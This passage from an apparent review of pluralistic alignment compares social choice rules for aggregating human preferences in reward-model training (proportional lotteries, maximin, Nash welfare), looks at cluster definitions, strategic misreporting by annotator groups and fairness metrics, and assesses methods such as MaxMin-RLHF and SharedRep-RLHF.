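Social choice theorists call the proportional lottery a random dictatorship, because it amounts to drawing a person at random and giving the response that person ranks first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* turns the idea into a weaker requirement, population-proportional alignment. It treats everyone whose first choice is y_k as one group, with share w_k, and requires that for every such group

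$$\pi(y_k) \ge \alpha\,w_k$$

where α is greater than 0 and at most 1, and may depend on the population. At α = 1 the policy must match the shares exactly.

Without a KL penalty, single-reward training and Nash learning both violate this requirement, however small α is. When there are two responses, both methods always give the more popular one, so the other group's response gets no probability. A second example from the same paper shows that the winning group need not be large. Suppose there are ten groups, with 11 per cent of people in the first, 9 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in each of the others. Each group has its own favourite response and is indifferent between the rest. The first group's response beats the second group's by 51 per cent to 49 and every other by 50.5 to 49.5. Both methods therefore always give the first group's response, although 89 per cent of people have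 a different favourite.

A KL penalty technically repairs the violation, but it can give the smaller group very little protection. In the earlier case of an 80 to 20 split with β = 0.1, the response that group prefers gets roughly five millionths of its proportional share.

The axiom depends only on first choices, which makes it a questionable test of fairness. In the 80/20 example, the Nash mixture never gives b, so it violates the axiom as badly as a policy that always gives a. Yet B gets 0.3 from the Nash mixture and only 0.2 from exact proportionality, which rules out c because c is nobody's first choice. The axiom also conflicts with majority rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* includes a proof that no rule can satisfy the axiom and also always give a response that beats every other in a majority vote.

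Even a developer who wants exact proportionality cannot compute it from pooled comparisons. Here are two populations of 100 people:

| First population | Second population |
|---|---|
| 80 people rank a, c, b | 60 people rank a, c, b |
| 20 people rank b, c, a | 20 people rank b, a, c |
| | 20 people rank c, a, b |

In both populations, a beats b, a beats c and c beats b, each by 80 to 20. The comparison data are identical, but the first population requires a lottery of 80 per cent a and 20 per cent b, while the second requires 60 per cent a, 20 per cent b and 20 per cent c.

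The comparison data do limit how large each group can be. People who rank c first pick it over everything else, so their share cannot exceed c's lowest win rate, which is 20 per cent in this example. The method proposed in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses such limits to get close to proportionality. But no method can guarantee much in the worst case. If there are M responses and every comparison is tied, the data give no reason to favour any response, and at least one will get a probability of 1/M or less. Half the people may rank that response first and the other half last, since this would also produce ties. Its supporters then get at most 2/M of their proportional share, or a tenth if there are 20 responses. This problem arises because the data contain only comparisons, and a developer could avoid it by asking each person to name a favourite from the whole list and counting the answers.

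### A range, a distribution or a model that users can steer

Sorensen and colleagues also define three kinds of pluralism in terms of how a model behaves. In the example, each resembles one of the outcomes above.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Reply c, which offers some of each, is a modest version of this approach. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that long answers typically include a few perspectives, so ordinary training may already encourage such replies. Sorensen and colleagues point out that people's preference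 for assertive answers may discourage them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a more recent method, which trains a single small model to produce the range directly.

Whether a small cluster's view appears in the reply depends on who decides which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, as one option, polling people and setting a minimum level of support. A 25 per cent minimum would exclude B's view from the reply. A 1 per cent minimum would make the reply long and might create a false balance between fringe claims and other views, though stating each view's level of support would reduce that risk. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, found only four eligible works on this kind of pluralism, and all four judged the range of views against a whole population rather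 than a particular country or subgroup. They therefore do not show whether members of a minority would recognise their own view in the answer.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If each person would answer with their favourite, the model's behaviour is the same as the proportional lottery. Sorensen and colleagues recommend such models mainly for simulating a population, for instance to try out a survey, and say they may be undesirable where a company needs controlled behaviour, as in customer support.

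Matching a distribution does not determine who receives which response. Giving A's members a and B's members b produces 80 per cent a and 20 per cent b overall, as the lottery does, but everyone gets 1. If B's members always got a and A's members got b a quarter of the time, the totals would be the same, but A would get 0.75 and B nothing. Wu and Bodhwani give a starker example with two groups of equal size. One group chooses an option 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall rate of 50 per cent.

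A steerable model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* counts personalisation as a form of steerability. Personalisation allows separate responses for each cluster, which in the example are better for both clusters than any single policy, but the assistant has to identify each user's cluster. If it does so correctly 80 per cent of the time for both clusters, both get 0.8. If it treats everybody as a member of A, it is also right 80 per cent of the time overall, but B gets nothing.

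Guessing a user's preference from their background also risks stereotyping, since many people from a religious community would prefer the secular reply. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can oversimplify the views they are meant to represent. Halpern and colleagues add that personalising to each user may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. If a user asks for a religious reply, the assistant doesn't have to guess, but Halpern and colleagues' concern still applies.

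### Who draws the clusters?

All the calculations so far take the two clusters as given. Under equal weight per cluster, redrawing them can change the result completely.

| Clusters | Average for a | Average for b | Average for c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | c |
| A split into two halves, and B | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 | a |
| A, and B split into two halves | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 | b |

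Everyone's preferences are the same in every row. Splitting a cluster in two doubles its weight relative to the others. If an analyst divides the 20 religious users by denomination, the assistant gives everybody a religious reply that 80 of the 100 do not want at all. A Nash product with one equal factor per cluster has the same weakness in a milder form. Splitting A in two changes its result from 0.6 for each cluster to about 0.67 for A and 0.5 for B.

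Share-weighted Nash welfare avoids the problem because each half of A has a weight of 0.4, which leaves the product unchanged. Equal weight per person and the proportional lottery avoid it for the same reason.

Dividing a cluster affects maximin only if the new clusters want different things. Suppose one member of A finds the mixed reply, c, worthless. Averaged in with the other 79, this person hardly affects the result. If this person were a separate cluster, maximin would switch from c to giving a and b half the time each. Everyone would then get 0.5, so the other 99 people would each lose 0.1 to benefit one person. Small clusters also make maximin vulnerable to noise. Wu and Bodhwani note that finer divisions leave fewer respondents in each group, and a rule that depends on the lowest estimate will often be responding to an unlucky sample.

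A developer could limit the choice by admitting only groups with a recognised stake. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, count a group as a legitimate stakeholder if a system's decision materially affects its welfare, rights, institutional role, domain authority or accountability obligations. This would exclude clusters that an algorithm finds in the data but that have little at stake. It would not settle whether the religious users are one group or several, since each denomination could show that the reply affects its members' welfare. The definition also admits institutions and experts alongside users, and leaves open how much weight each should have.

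The safest course may be to use a rule that gives the same result no matter how people with the same preferences are grouped, and to give extra weight only to groups the developer has named in advance for a stated reason, such as legal protection or serious need.

### What happens when groups exaggerate?

Some rules reward a group for understating how much it values replies. Suppose B's members report that every reply is worth half its true value to them. Maximin then gives b 37.5 per cent of the time and c the rest, which raises B's true utility from 0.6 to 0.75 and lowers A's to 0.375.

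Average utility has the opposite weakness, since it rewards claims of great intensity. If one member of B claimed that b was worth more than 61, the average would favour b over a. Sorensen and colleagues call this vulnerability "fanatical influence", and it is a problem even if the person is sincere. Limiting everyone's utilities to between 0 and 1 prevents it, but also hides cases where someone really has much more at stake.

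Rescaling a group's utilities does not change which policy maximises Nash welfare, because halving all of B's utilities, for example, multiplies every product by the same number. Groups can still gain by understating how much they value the compromise, c. If A's members claimed that c was worth only 0.5 to them, the policy would choose it 40 per cent of the time instead of 50. A would then get 0.84 and B 0.24.

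Like maximin, Nash welfare depends on where zero utility is set. Adding 1 to B's utility for every response would make the policy always give response a, because B would no longer seem to get nothing from it. A developer therefore needs a defensible zero point, such as the starting model's reply or no reply.

The second axiom in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* limits what a group can gain by misreporting its rankings. Whatever the members of group k report, the probability of their favourite must satisfy

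$$\pi(y_k) \le \gamma_1 w_k + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 > 0,\quad \gamma_1+\gamma_2 = 1$$

A group can then be certain of getting its favourite only if it includes everybody. The limit depends on γ₁. When γ₁ is 1, a group with 20 per cent of the people gets its favourite at most 20 per cent of the time, but when γ₁ is 0.5, the maximum rises to 60 per cent. The axiom limits how over-represented a group can be, but it does not remove the incentive to lie.

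Single-reward training violates it because annotators can defeat a rival response by ranking it last, as in the example with long, medium and short replies. Nash learning violates it too. Suppose three groups have 34.3, 32.3 and 33.3 per cent of the people, and each is indifferent between the other two groups' favourites. Nash learning always gives the first group's favourite. Now suppose the third group claims to prefer the second group's favourite to the first's. The second group's favourite then beats the first's by a wide margin, while the first's still narrowly beats the third's and the third's still narrowly beats the second's. Nash learning now mixes the three, giving the third group's favourite 94 per cent of the time because it never loses by more than a narrow margin.

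Under random dictatorship, nobody gains by lying about their first choice, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and reporting truthfully then gets them the outcome they most want. Random dictatorship is therefore a natural reference point in work on alignment rules that nobody can manipulate, such as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). A group can still increase its share of the draw by opening extra accounts or giving more feedback, which would also help it under any rule that weights clusters by size.

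### Questions with a right answer

Suppose 80 per cent of people think a landlord has 30 days to return a deposit, and 20 per cent know that the legal limit is 14. A proportional lottery would give tenants the wrong deadline four times in five. Averaging the answers would give about 27 days, which is wrong every time. Giving preferences equal importance is the wrong goal here because the tenant needs the correct deadline.

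Sorensen and colleagues allow for this by separating correct answers from reasonable ones, and a model needs to present a range only where no single answer is correct. However, they count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. The second criterion would let a widespread mistake count as correct, such as the approval of the indoor barbecue by nine annotators in ten. A developer should therefore settle the factual parts of a reply by evidence and use a weighting rule only for the rest, such as the tone or which lawful option to mention first.

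A lottery can treat someone poorly even when there is no right answer. If an assistant mentioned the Pell Grant in a fifth of conversations because a fifth of its users needed the information, most of those students would still not get it. The rules also treat every preference as deserving some weight, so a developer has to decide beforehand which ones do not.

### Which moral view supports which rule?

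Equal weight per person is the utilitarian rule, under which a benefit matters equally whoever receives it. The economist John Harsanyi defended it with a thought experiment much like Rawls's veil of ignorance. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 users would expect 0.8 from always giving a, 0.7 from the Nash mixture, 0.68 from the lottery and 0.6 from c, and so should choose a. Rawls thought that people who did not know their chances would protect themselves against the worst position, which supports maximin and therefore c. The two disagreed about how much risk it is reasonable to take with one's whole life. Harsanyi's answer is fairly convincing for the style of a chatbot's reply, where the risk is small, but much less convincing for advice that could lead someone to miss out on a college education.

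Chakraborty and colleagues take maximin from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, and Sorensen and colleagues call it Rawlsian. That label needs some care, because Rawls's principle favours those who have the least rights, income and opportunities under the main institutions of society. The group an assistant serves worst could be wealthy professionals who want longer replies, and Rawls's theory gives them no priority.

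Nash welfare suits people who think benefits matter more when they go to someone who has less, but who would not sacrifice everything else for the worst-served group. It also has roots in bargaining theory, where the product multiplies each side's gains compared with having no agreement. On that view, B can insist on gaining something, but not on gaining as much as a group four times its size.

Giving each cluster equal weight treats groups as parties to an agreement, as the US Senate does by giving every state two seats. This is easiest to defend when the groups have a collective life to protect, such as a language or a religion. The case for it is weak when a cluster's members share only a formatting preference, such as liking bullet points.

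The proportional lottery assumes that people with equal claims to something they cannot share should have equal chances of getting it. In the example they can share, but the lottery does not let them. Bao and colleagues warn that a model trained to maximise average preference may suit "no one in particular", but here maximising the average suits A perfectly. Only the rules that favour the minority most choose c, the reply that is nobody's favourite. Whether choosing c is a fault depends on whether people would rather have their favourite some of the time or something acceptable every time.

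Separate responses fit the liberal principle that people should decide for themselves in matters that mainly concern them. The reply a grieving person receives is such a matter, so if they have said which kind of comfort they want, there is little reason to let the other 99 people influence it. The principle doesn't help when the assistant knows nothing about the user, or when it writes one text for everybody, such as a condolence notice from a city council. In those cases a developer still has to choose one of the other rules.

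## How can unequal treatment be measured?

A developer who has chosen a rule still has to check whether the trained model follows it, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of this. In the simulated test with ten majority annotators for every minority annotator, the reward model's accuracy was 0.716 for the majority's choices and 0.42 for the minority's, but the weighted average was 0.689. That average would have fallen only to 0.651 if the reward model had got every one of the minority's choices wrong.

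Ratings from real people show a similar problem. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then applied Nash learning to the pooled comparisons. The resulting policy gave higher average satisfaction than picking a coffee at random, but lower satisfaction for several of the groups they had defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise.

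### Six measures

Let S_u be the score of group u, such as the reward model's accuracy on its choices or the average utility its members get.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Worst-group score:}\quad & \min_u S_u\\
\text{Gap:}\quad & \max_u S_u-\min_u S_u\\
\text{Shortfall ratio for group }u\text{:}\quad & \frac{\max_{\pi'} U_u(\pi')}{U_u(\pi)}\\
\text{Share ratio:}\quad & \min_k \frac{\pi(y_k)}{w_k}\\
\text{Distance from preferences:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |\pi(y)-p(y)|\\
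\text{Fairness index:}\quad & \frac{1}{1+(\sigma/\mu)^2}
\end{aligned}$$

Here U_u(π) is the group's average utility under policy π, w_k is the share of people whose favourite response is y_k, and p(y) is the share who would choose y. The symbols μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the groups' scores.

Maximin is meant to raise the worst-group score. The share ratio tests for proportionality, and the distance tests whether a model is distributionally pluralistic. The shortfall ratio measures how much a group loses by sharing a policy with everyone else. The gap and the fairness index test whether results are equal, which none of the six rules requires for its own sake.

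The table applies the measures to the example in which 80 users want a secular reply (a), 20 want a religious one (b), and a mixed reply (c) is worth 0.6 to everyone.

| Policy | Worst group | Gap | Largest shortfall ratio | Share ratio | Distance | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0 | 1 | No limit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Always c | 0.6 | 0 | 1.67 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a half the time, c half the time | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.33 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
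| a 80% of the time, b 20% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Each group's favourite | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Giving separate responses is the only policy that does best on every measure. Among the shared policies, always giving c does best on four measures and worst on the two that count first choices. A developer who picks the measure after seeing the results can therefore make almost any policy look fair.

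The gap can shrink because the best-served group does worse, and it can also understate an improvement. When Gopinadh and colleagues fitted separate reward models in their simulation, the gap fell only from 15.9 to 9.6 points, but the lowest group accuracy rose from 40.3 to 63.5 per cent, and a different group became the worst served.

The shortfall ratio, which Brodkey and colleagues call group distortion, accounts for some groups being harder to please. It divides the result a group would get from the best single policy for that group by the result it actually gets, with both policies under the same limit on departing from the starting model. In the coffee study, the worst group's ratio averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 when everyone got a coffee at random. The ratio can fall below 1 if a policy gives different members different responses. It also depends on where the rating scale's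 zero is. If the best policy earns an average rating of 4 and the actual policy earns 3, the ratio is 1.33 on a scale from 1 to 5 but 1.5 when that scale is converted to run from 0 to 1.

Calculating a language model's share ratio requires sorting its many possible texts into kinds of response. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* avoids this in one test by allowing only ten answers, each a colour. In that test, a DPO model beat the starting model 86 per cent of the time, the highest win rate of any method tested, but its share ratio was zero to four decimal places. For open-ended answers, the paper uses GPT-4.1 to sort the responses, and it describes accurate measurement in language models as an open challenge.

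Distance from preferences has a serious weakness as a measure of how a policy treats minorities, because it weights each cluster by its size. A policy that drops the favourite response of a 1 per cent cluster and gives the spare probability to the others is only 0.01 away from a perfect match. Xiao and colleagues use a related measure, the KL divergence between the policy's preference within a pair of responses and the reward model's. A policy can get a perfect score on this measure by matching a reward model that has already lost a minority's preferences through averaging.

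### A fairness index close to 1

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), which proposes a training method, calculates the fairness index for each question and averages the results. High values are easy to get. If nine of ten groups score 1 and the tenth scores 0, the index is 0.9. On a set of international survey questions, the models' average index was about 0.94 before any of the paper's training.

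The index can also rise while the worst-served group does slightly worse. Srewa and colleagues compared training one small model on the average of the groups' rewards with training it on the lowest group reward.

| Training reward | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the groups | 0.9695 | 0.839 | 0.812 |
| Lowest group | 0.9995 | 0.834 | 0.808 |

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports a fairness index between 0.83 and 0.98 for a baseline with supervised fine-tuning but no preference-based training. The baseline's alignment scores were consistently lower than those of models trained on preferences. A model can have a high index because it serves everyone equally badly, so the index means little without the alignment scores.

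Like average utility, an index averaged over questions is the same whether groups take turns losing or one group always loses. Averaging each group's scores over the questions and then taking the lowest average separates the two cases. Suppose that on each question, one group in ten scores 0 and the rest score 1. The lowest average is 0.9 if the groups take turns losing equally often, and 0 if the same group always loses. Srewa and colleagues report this figure too. However, because many countries answered only some of the survey questions, the study scores each group against another model's prediction of its answers. Any errors in those predictions therefore affect the scores.

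### Why raw reward scores cannot be compared

Fitting a reward model to each group and comparing the groups' average rewards doesn't show which group is served worst, because those rewards have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model would make that group look far better served without changing any of the model's predictions about which responses the group prefers.

The scores' unit is arbitrary too, because a group whose choices are half as sharp gets scores half as far apart, even if its members care just as much. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons cannot separate reward from attention either. A near-even split may mean that people are indifferent or that they missed a subtle difference. The paper advises being especially suspicious of such splits when the pair concerns safety.

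In economic theory, *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) defines people's utilities as comparable only when they share a common unit. A developer could try to create such a unit by asking people how many minutes they would wait for the reply they prefer, though a minute matters more to some people than to others.

Ratings on a shared scale do not provide such a unit. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) gives the example of one person who scores everything between 0 and 10 and another who scores everything between 90 and 100, and notes that standardising each person's scores does not necessarily solve the problem. Real annotators differ in this way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' mean scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that used either extreme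 score ranged from 10 to 81 per cent.

A large difference between two reward scores does not show that people agree on which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models produced similar score differences for pairs that divided annotators and pairs with high agreement, even after training on every annotator's label.

Choices are easier to compare across groups. Members of each group can judge the model's reply against the same reference reply, and the share of comparisons the model wins means the same thing for every group. A reward model's accuracy still has to be adjusted for how consistently people choose. Gopinadh and colleagues gave two simulated groups a consistency of 85 per cent and the third 80 per cent. If raters pick their group's kind of response that often, even a perfect reward model would be five percentage points less accurate for the third group.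 Researchers could estimate the highest possible accuracy for each group by asking people to judge some pairs twice.

### How to find the clusters

All these measures need a list of groups. A developer can ask people how they identify, record standard demographic traits, or group people by their choices.

Asking about identity can bring in communities that standard forms leave out, but some people will not answer, and an identity may have little to do with what someone wants from an assistant. Demographic categories let researchers compare a sample with a census, but they can make a large gap in accuracy look small. Suppose a reward model has an accuracy of 0.716 for one cluster and 0.42 for another, as in the simulated test, and the cluster with the lower accuracy includes 30 per cent of one ethnic group and 10 per cent of another. The accuracies for the two ethnic groups then differ by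 about 6 percentage points, although those for the clusters differ by about 30. Li and colleagues also found a median gap of 6 points by ethnicity, which does not rule out a much larger gap between clusters.

Researchers can find clusters directly by grouping people according to their choices. Chakraborty and colleagues start with one reward model per cluster and assign each person to the model that best predicts their choices. They then refit each model to the people assigned to it and repeat both steps until the results settle. In their simulation, where two groups had conflicting instructions, every user was in the right cluster after four rounds.

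Real people will be harder to assign to a cluster. Someone who picks their own cluster's response 60 per cent of the time and makes only five comparisons would have a 32 per cent chance of looking like a member of the opposite cluster. The method also puts each person in only one cluster, even if two reward models predict their choices almost equally well.

Gopinadh and colleagues instead represented each rater by the average content and length of the responses that rater preferred, and divided the raters into three clusters. They report two checks on the result.

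The silhouette score compares a rater's average distance to others in the same cluster, a, with the average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean that clusters overlap. The researchers' average of 0.199 means that raters were typically only about a fifth closer to their own cluster than to the next one. The researchers attribute the low average to groups that differed more in style than in meaning, a difference their representation captured poorly.

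The adjusted Rand index compares the clusters found with the true groups. It measures how often the two groupings agree on whether a pair of raters belongs together, and corrects for agreement by chance. Random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The clusters scored 0.443. With three groups of 20 and evenly spread errors, that corresponds to about 13 misplaced raters out of 60, so the score is not the share of raters placed correctly. These were simulated raters with fairly consistent preferences, so real clusters may be harder to recover. With real people there are no true groups to check against, but a developer can cluster two halves of each person's choices separately and see whether the results match.

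Assigning people to the wrong cluster distorts small clusters the most. If there are 1,000 majority users and 100 minority users, with the same accuracies of 0.716 and 0.42, and a fifth of each group is put in the wrong cluster, the cluster meant to represent the minority contains 80 minority users and 200 majority users. Its measured accuracy is 0.63, and the measured gap between the clusters shrinks from 30 points to 8. A reward model trained on that cluster would learn mostly from the majority, and any extra weight a developer gave the cluster would go mostly to majority users.

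A developer can also make the opposite error by searching the data for badly served clusters and then measuring the gap on the same data. The gap measured this way will partly be noise. Brodkey and colleagues reserved about a tenth of their data for choosing groups and measured results on the rest.

### How many comparisons are enough?

For an accuracy P measured on n independent comparisons, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

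$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}$$

A measured accuracy of 60 per cent has a margin of error of 15 percentage points either way if it comes from 40 comparisons, and 3 points if it comes from 1,000. With 40 comparisons, the reward model could be doing worse than guessing or be right three quarters of the time.

Comparisons from the same person are usually not independent. If 50 people make 20 comparisons each, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 comparisons give about as much information as 345 independent ones. The margin of error is then about 5 points. Recruiting more people usually reduces it more than asking the same people for more comparisons.

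The measured gap between two groups includes the sampling error of both. Gopinadh and colleagues had 971 comparisons and held out a quarter of the raters for testing, which leaves about 80 comparisons per group if the groups were equally represented. Even if those comparisons were independent, the margin of error on a gap between two groups would be about 15 points. That is almost as large as the 15.9-point gap they found, and the 6.3-point reduction could easily be noise.

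Picking the best and worst groups after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the gap between them, especially when there are many groups. If ten groups have the same true accuracy of 60 per cent and 100 comparisons each, the gap between the best and worst will average about 15 points by chance alone. With three such groups, it would average about 8. To check whether chance could explain a gap, a developer can shuffle the group labels among the participants many times and see how often a gap at least as large as the observed one appears.

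A larger gap between groups is not always more statistically certain. In the audit by Li and colleagues, one reward model had a 10.1-point gap by religion with a p-value of 0.22, meaning that differences at least this strong would arise about a fifth of the time if the groups were alike. Another had a 2.0-point gap by marital status with a p-value of 0.0003. The smaller gap is better established, but it may matter much less to users.

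Detecting a true 5-point gap with 80 per cent probability takes roughly 1,500 independent comparisons per group. A random sample would need about 150,000 comparisons to include that many from a group that is 1 per cent of the population. Recruiting extra members of small groups is far cheaper, and weighting can then restore the correct population average.

### Overlapping groups and privacy

Auditing one trait at a time can miss a gap. Suppose a reward model is 70 per cent accurate for older men and younger women, and 50 per cent accurate for older women and younger men. If the four groups are equally large, average accuracy is 60 per cent for men, for women, for older people and for younger people.

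Checking every combination of traits soon becomes impractical, since six yes-or-no traits produce 64 combinations. The 1,500 participants in PRISM would average 23 people per combination. Brodkey and colleagues instead name a limited number of groups in advance and let them overlap. Adding groups raises the error bound for their training method only slightly, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Group size has a much larger effect, since a group a quarter of the size has about twice the error. The bound does not cover a combination that nobody named, so developers still need to ask which combinations are likely to matter.

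Small groups also create a privacy problem. If an audit reports results for a combination of religion, age and region that fits one participant, anyone who knows that person can learn how they answered. Grouping people by their choices avoids asking about identity, but someone who always picks replies that affirm a particular faith has probably revealed their religion.

In the system described by Srewa and colleagues, each group keeps its preference data to itself and sends the developer only its rewards for the model's responses. This assumes that somebody within each group already holds the members' data, and the rewards still reveal the group's collective views. Another precaution is to publish results only for groups above a minimum size, but that would leave out the people an audit is most likely to overlook. An independent auditor could store people's identities separately from their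 conversations and report problems in very small groups to the developer without publishing the figures.

### An audit procedure

1. Before testing, write down which rule the model should follow and choose the measure that matches it. Report the average and the worst-group score as well.
2. Name the groups and combinations to check, with a reason for each. If some clusters come from people's choices, find them in one part of the data and test them in another.
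3. Recruit enough people from each group to detect a gap that would matter, with extra recruitment for small groups. Collect only the identity data the audit needs, and store it separately.
4. Ask every group to judge the same responses to the same prompts, and repeat some pairs to measure consistency.
5. Compare each group's result with what a model trained for that group alone achieves.
6. Calculate margins of error that allow for several answers from one person, and use shuffled labels to test the gap.
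7. Check whether the same people lose on many prompts, and ask them how much those losses matter.

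## Do methods that protect minority preferences work?

Once an audit finds a badly served cluster, a developer can try a training method designed to serve it better. Several such methods have improved results for a small cluster, often with little measured loss for the larger one. But most of the experiments were small and used simulated preferences, and some of the gains could be due to chance.

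### Training for the worst-served cluster

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the maximin rule in three steps:

1. Sort annotators into clusters by their choices and fit a reward model to each cluster. This is the clustering procedure described earlier, known as expectation-maximisation.
2. Have the current policy answer a batch of prompts, and calculate each cluster's average reward.
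3. Update the policy to raise the reward of the cluster with the lowest average, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 2.

The developer has to know which comparisons came from the same person and choose the number of clusters, but does not need demographic data.

The main test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated three pairs of annotator groups with conflicting instructions, including the pair in which one group wanted answers for schoolchildren and the other wanted answers for PhD students. GPT-4 then judged, from each group's point of view, whether the trained model's replies to 50 prompts were better than the starting model's. The table shows how often the trained model won, averaged over the three pairs. Group B is the minority wherever the ratio is unequal.

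| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward model, 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward model, 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward model, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward model, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the 10:1 model by about 12 percentage points for group B, with no loss for group A. However, MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 model, where the gain is only 4.3 points. Balancing the data accounts for nearly two thirds of the 12-point difference. The margin of error is about 14 points for a win rate from 50 prompts and about 8 points for an average over three such tests, so the 4.3-point gain could easily be due to chance.

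Neither group lost, which is also odd. If one group always preferred the reply that the other rejected, their win rates would add up to 100, but MaxMin-RLHF's win rates for the schoolchildren and PhD pair were 57.5 and 60. Either training improved something that both groups valued, or GPT-4 did not apply the instructions strictly. Similarly, in the film-review experiment, MaxMin-RLHF was able to produce reviews that were both positive and short because neither group objected to what the other wanted. These tests therefore show little about how much a majority loses when the groups' interests conflict. In the earlier example of 80 users who want a secular reply and 20 who want a religious one, maximin cuts the majority's utility from 1 to 0.6.

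Another weakness of step 2 is that it compares average rewards from separately fitted reward models, which have no common zero, so an arbitrary constant can determine which cluster the policy trains for. A developer could subtract the starting model's average reward for each cluster and compare the gains, but the published algorithm does not do this, and the units would still differ.

In the comparison by Srewa and colleagues, training on the lowest group reward did not help even the worst-served group. Their method, APPA, is a compromise between that approach and training on the average reward. It shifts weight towards groups that have scored badly so far, without giving all the weight to one group at each step. It requires knowing who belongs to which group.

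### When the worst-served cluster is also small

A maximin method can protect a cluster only if its reward model has learned what people in that cluster prefer. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority's share fell. The minority needed a share of about 20 per cent to reach what they call "some form of parity" with the majority.

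That figure should not be read as a general threshold, because the error in a cluster's reward model depends mainly on how many comparisons the cluster has supplied, and shrinks roughly with the square root of that number. One per cent of a million comparisons is 10,000, while 20 per cent of a thousand is 200. A small cluster in a very large dataset may therefore have enough comparisons to train an accurate reward model.

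The remedy is to let the groups share part of the reward model. A language model represents a prompt and response as a long list of numbers, φ(x, y), and MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate weight on each number for every group. SharedRep-RLHF uses

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^{\top} B\,w_u$$

where the matrix B combines the numbers into a few traits and w_u records how much group u cares about each trait. Everybody's comparisons help to fit B. For the film reviews, φ has 768 numbers and there are two traits, so a small group's own data has to settle only two weights. Policy training then follows the maximin rule as before. The method assumes that the developer already knows each annotator's group, although a developer could find the groups by clustering first.

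Mukherjee and colleagues tested the idea without human annotators, by calculating each group's preferences from formulas. In the film test, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority's score was 70 per cent positive sentiment and 30 per cent brevity. In the school mathematics test, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20 per cent. The majority gave the other 80 per cent to brevity, and the minority gave it to elaborate, step-by-step explanation. The groups in each test therefore had one preference in common by design. The table shows the minority's average score.

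| Minority's share | Film reviews: MaxMin | Film reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin policy trained on the true formulas scored 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for mathematics, so both methods fell well short of what was possible. SharedRep-RLHF scored higher than MaxMin-RLHF for film reviews at every minority share. In mathematics it scored higher at shares up to 10 per cent and lower at 15 and 20 per cent, where the minority had enough data of its own. MaxMin-RLHF's mathematics score was higher with a 1 per cent minority than with 5 or 10 per cent, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

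How much the majority loses depends on the measure. In the film test with a 5 per cent minority, the majority's average score was higher under SharedRep-RLHF than under MaxMin-RLHF. But SharedRep-RLHF's replies beat those of the policy trained on the true formulas only 15 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for MaxMin-RLHF.

In a third test, on everyday dialogue, the majority cared mostly about harmlessness and the minority only about helpfulness. The majority had the lower scores, so a maximin method, which tries to raise the lowest group's score, should have helped them. With a 1 per cent minority, SharedRep-RLHF instead lowered the majority's score from −0.119 to −0.329 and raised the minority's from −0.038 to 0.017. Mukherjee and colleagues present the minority's gain as a success, but by the maximin rule the result was worse.

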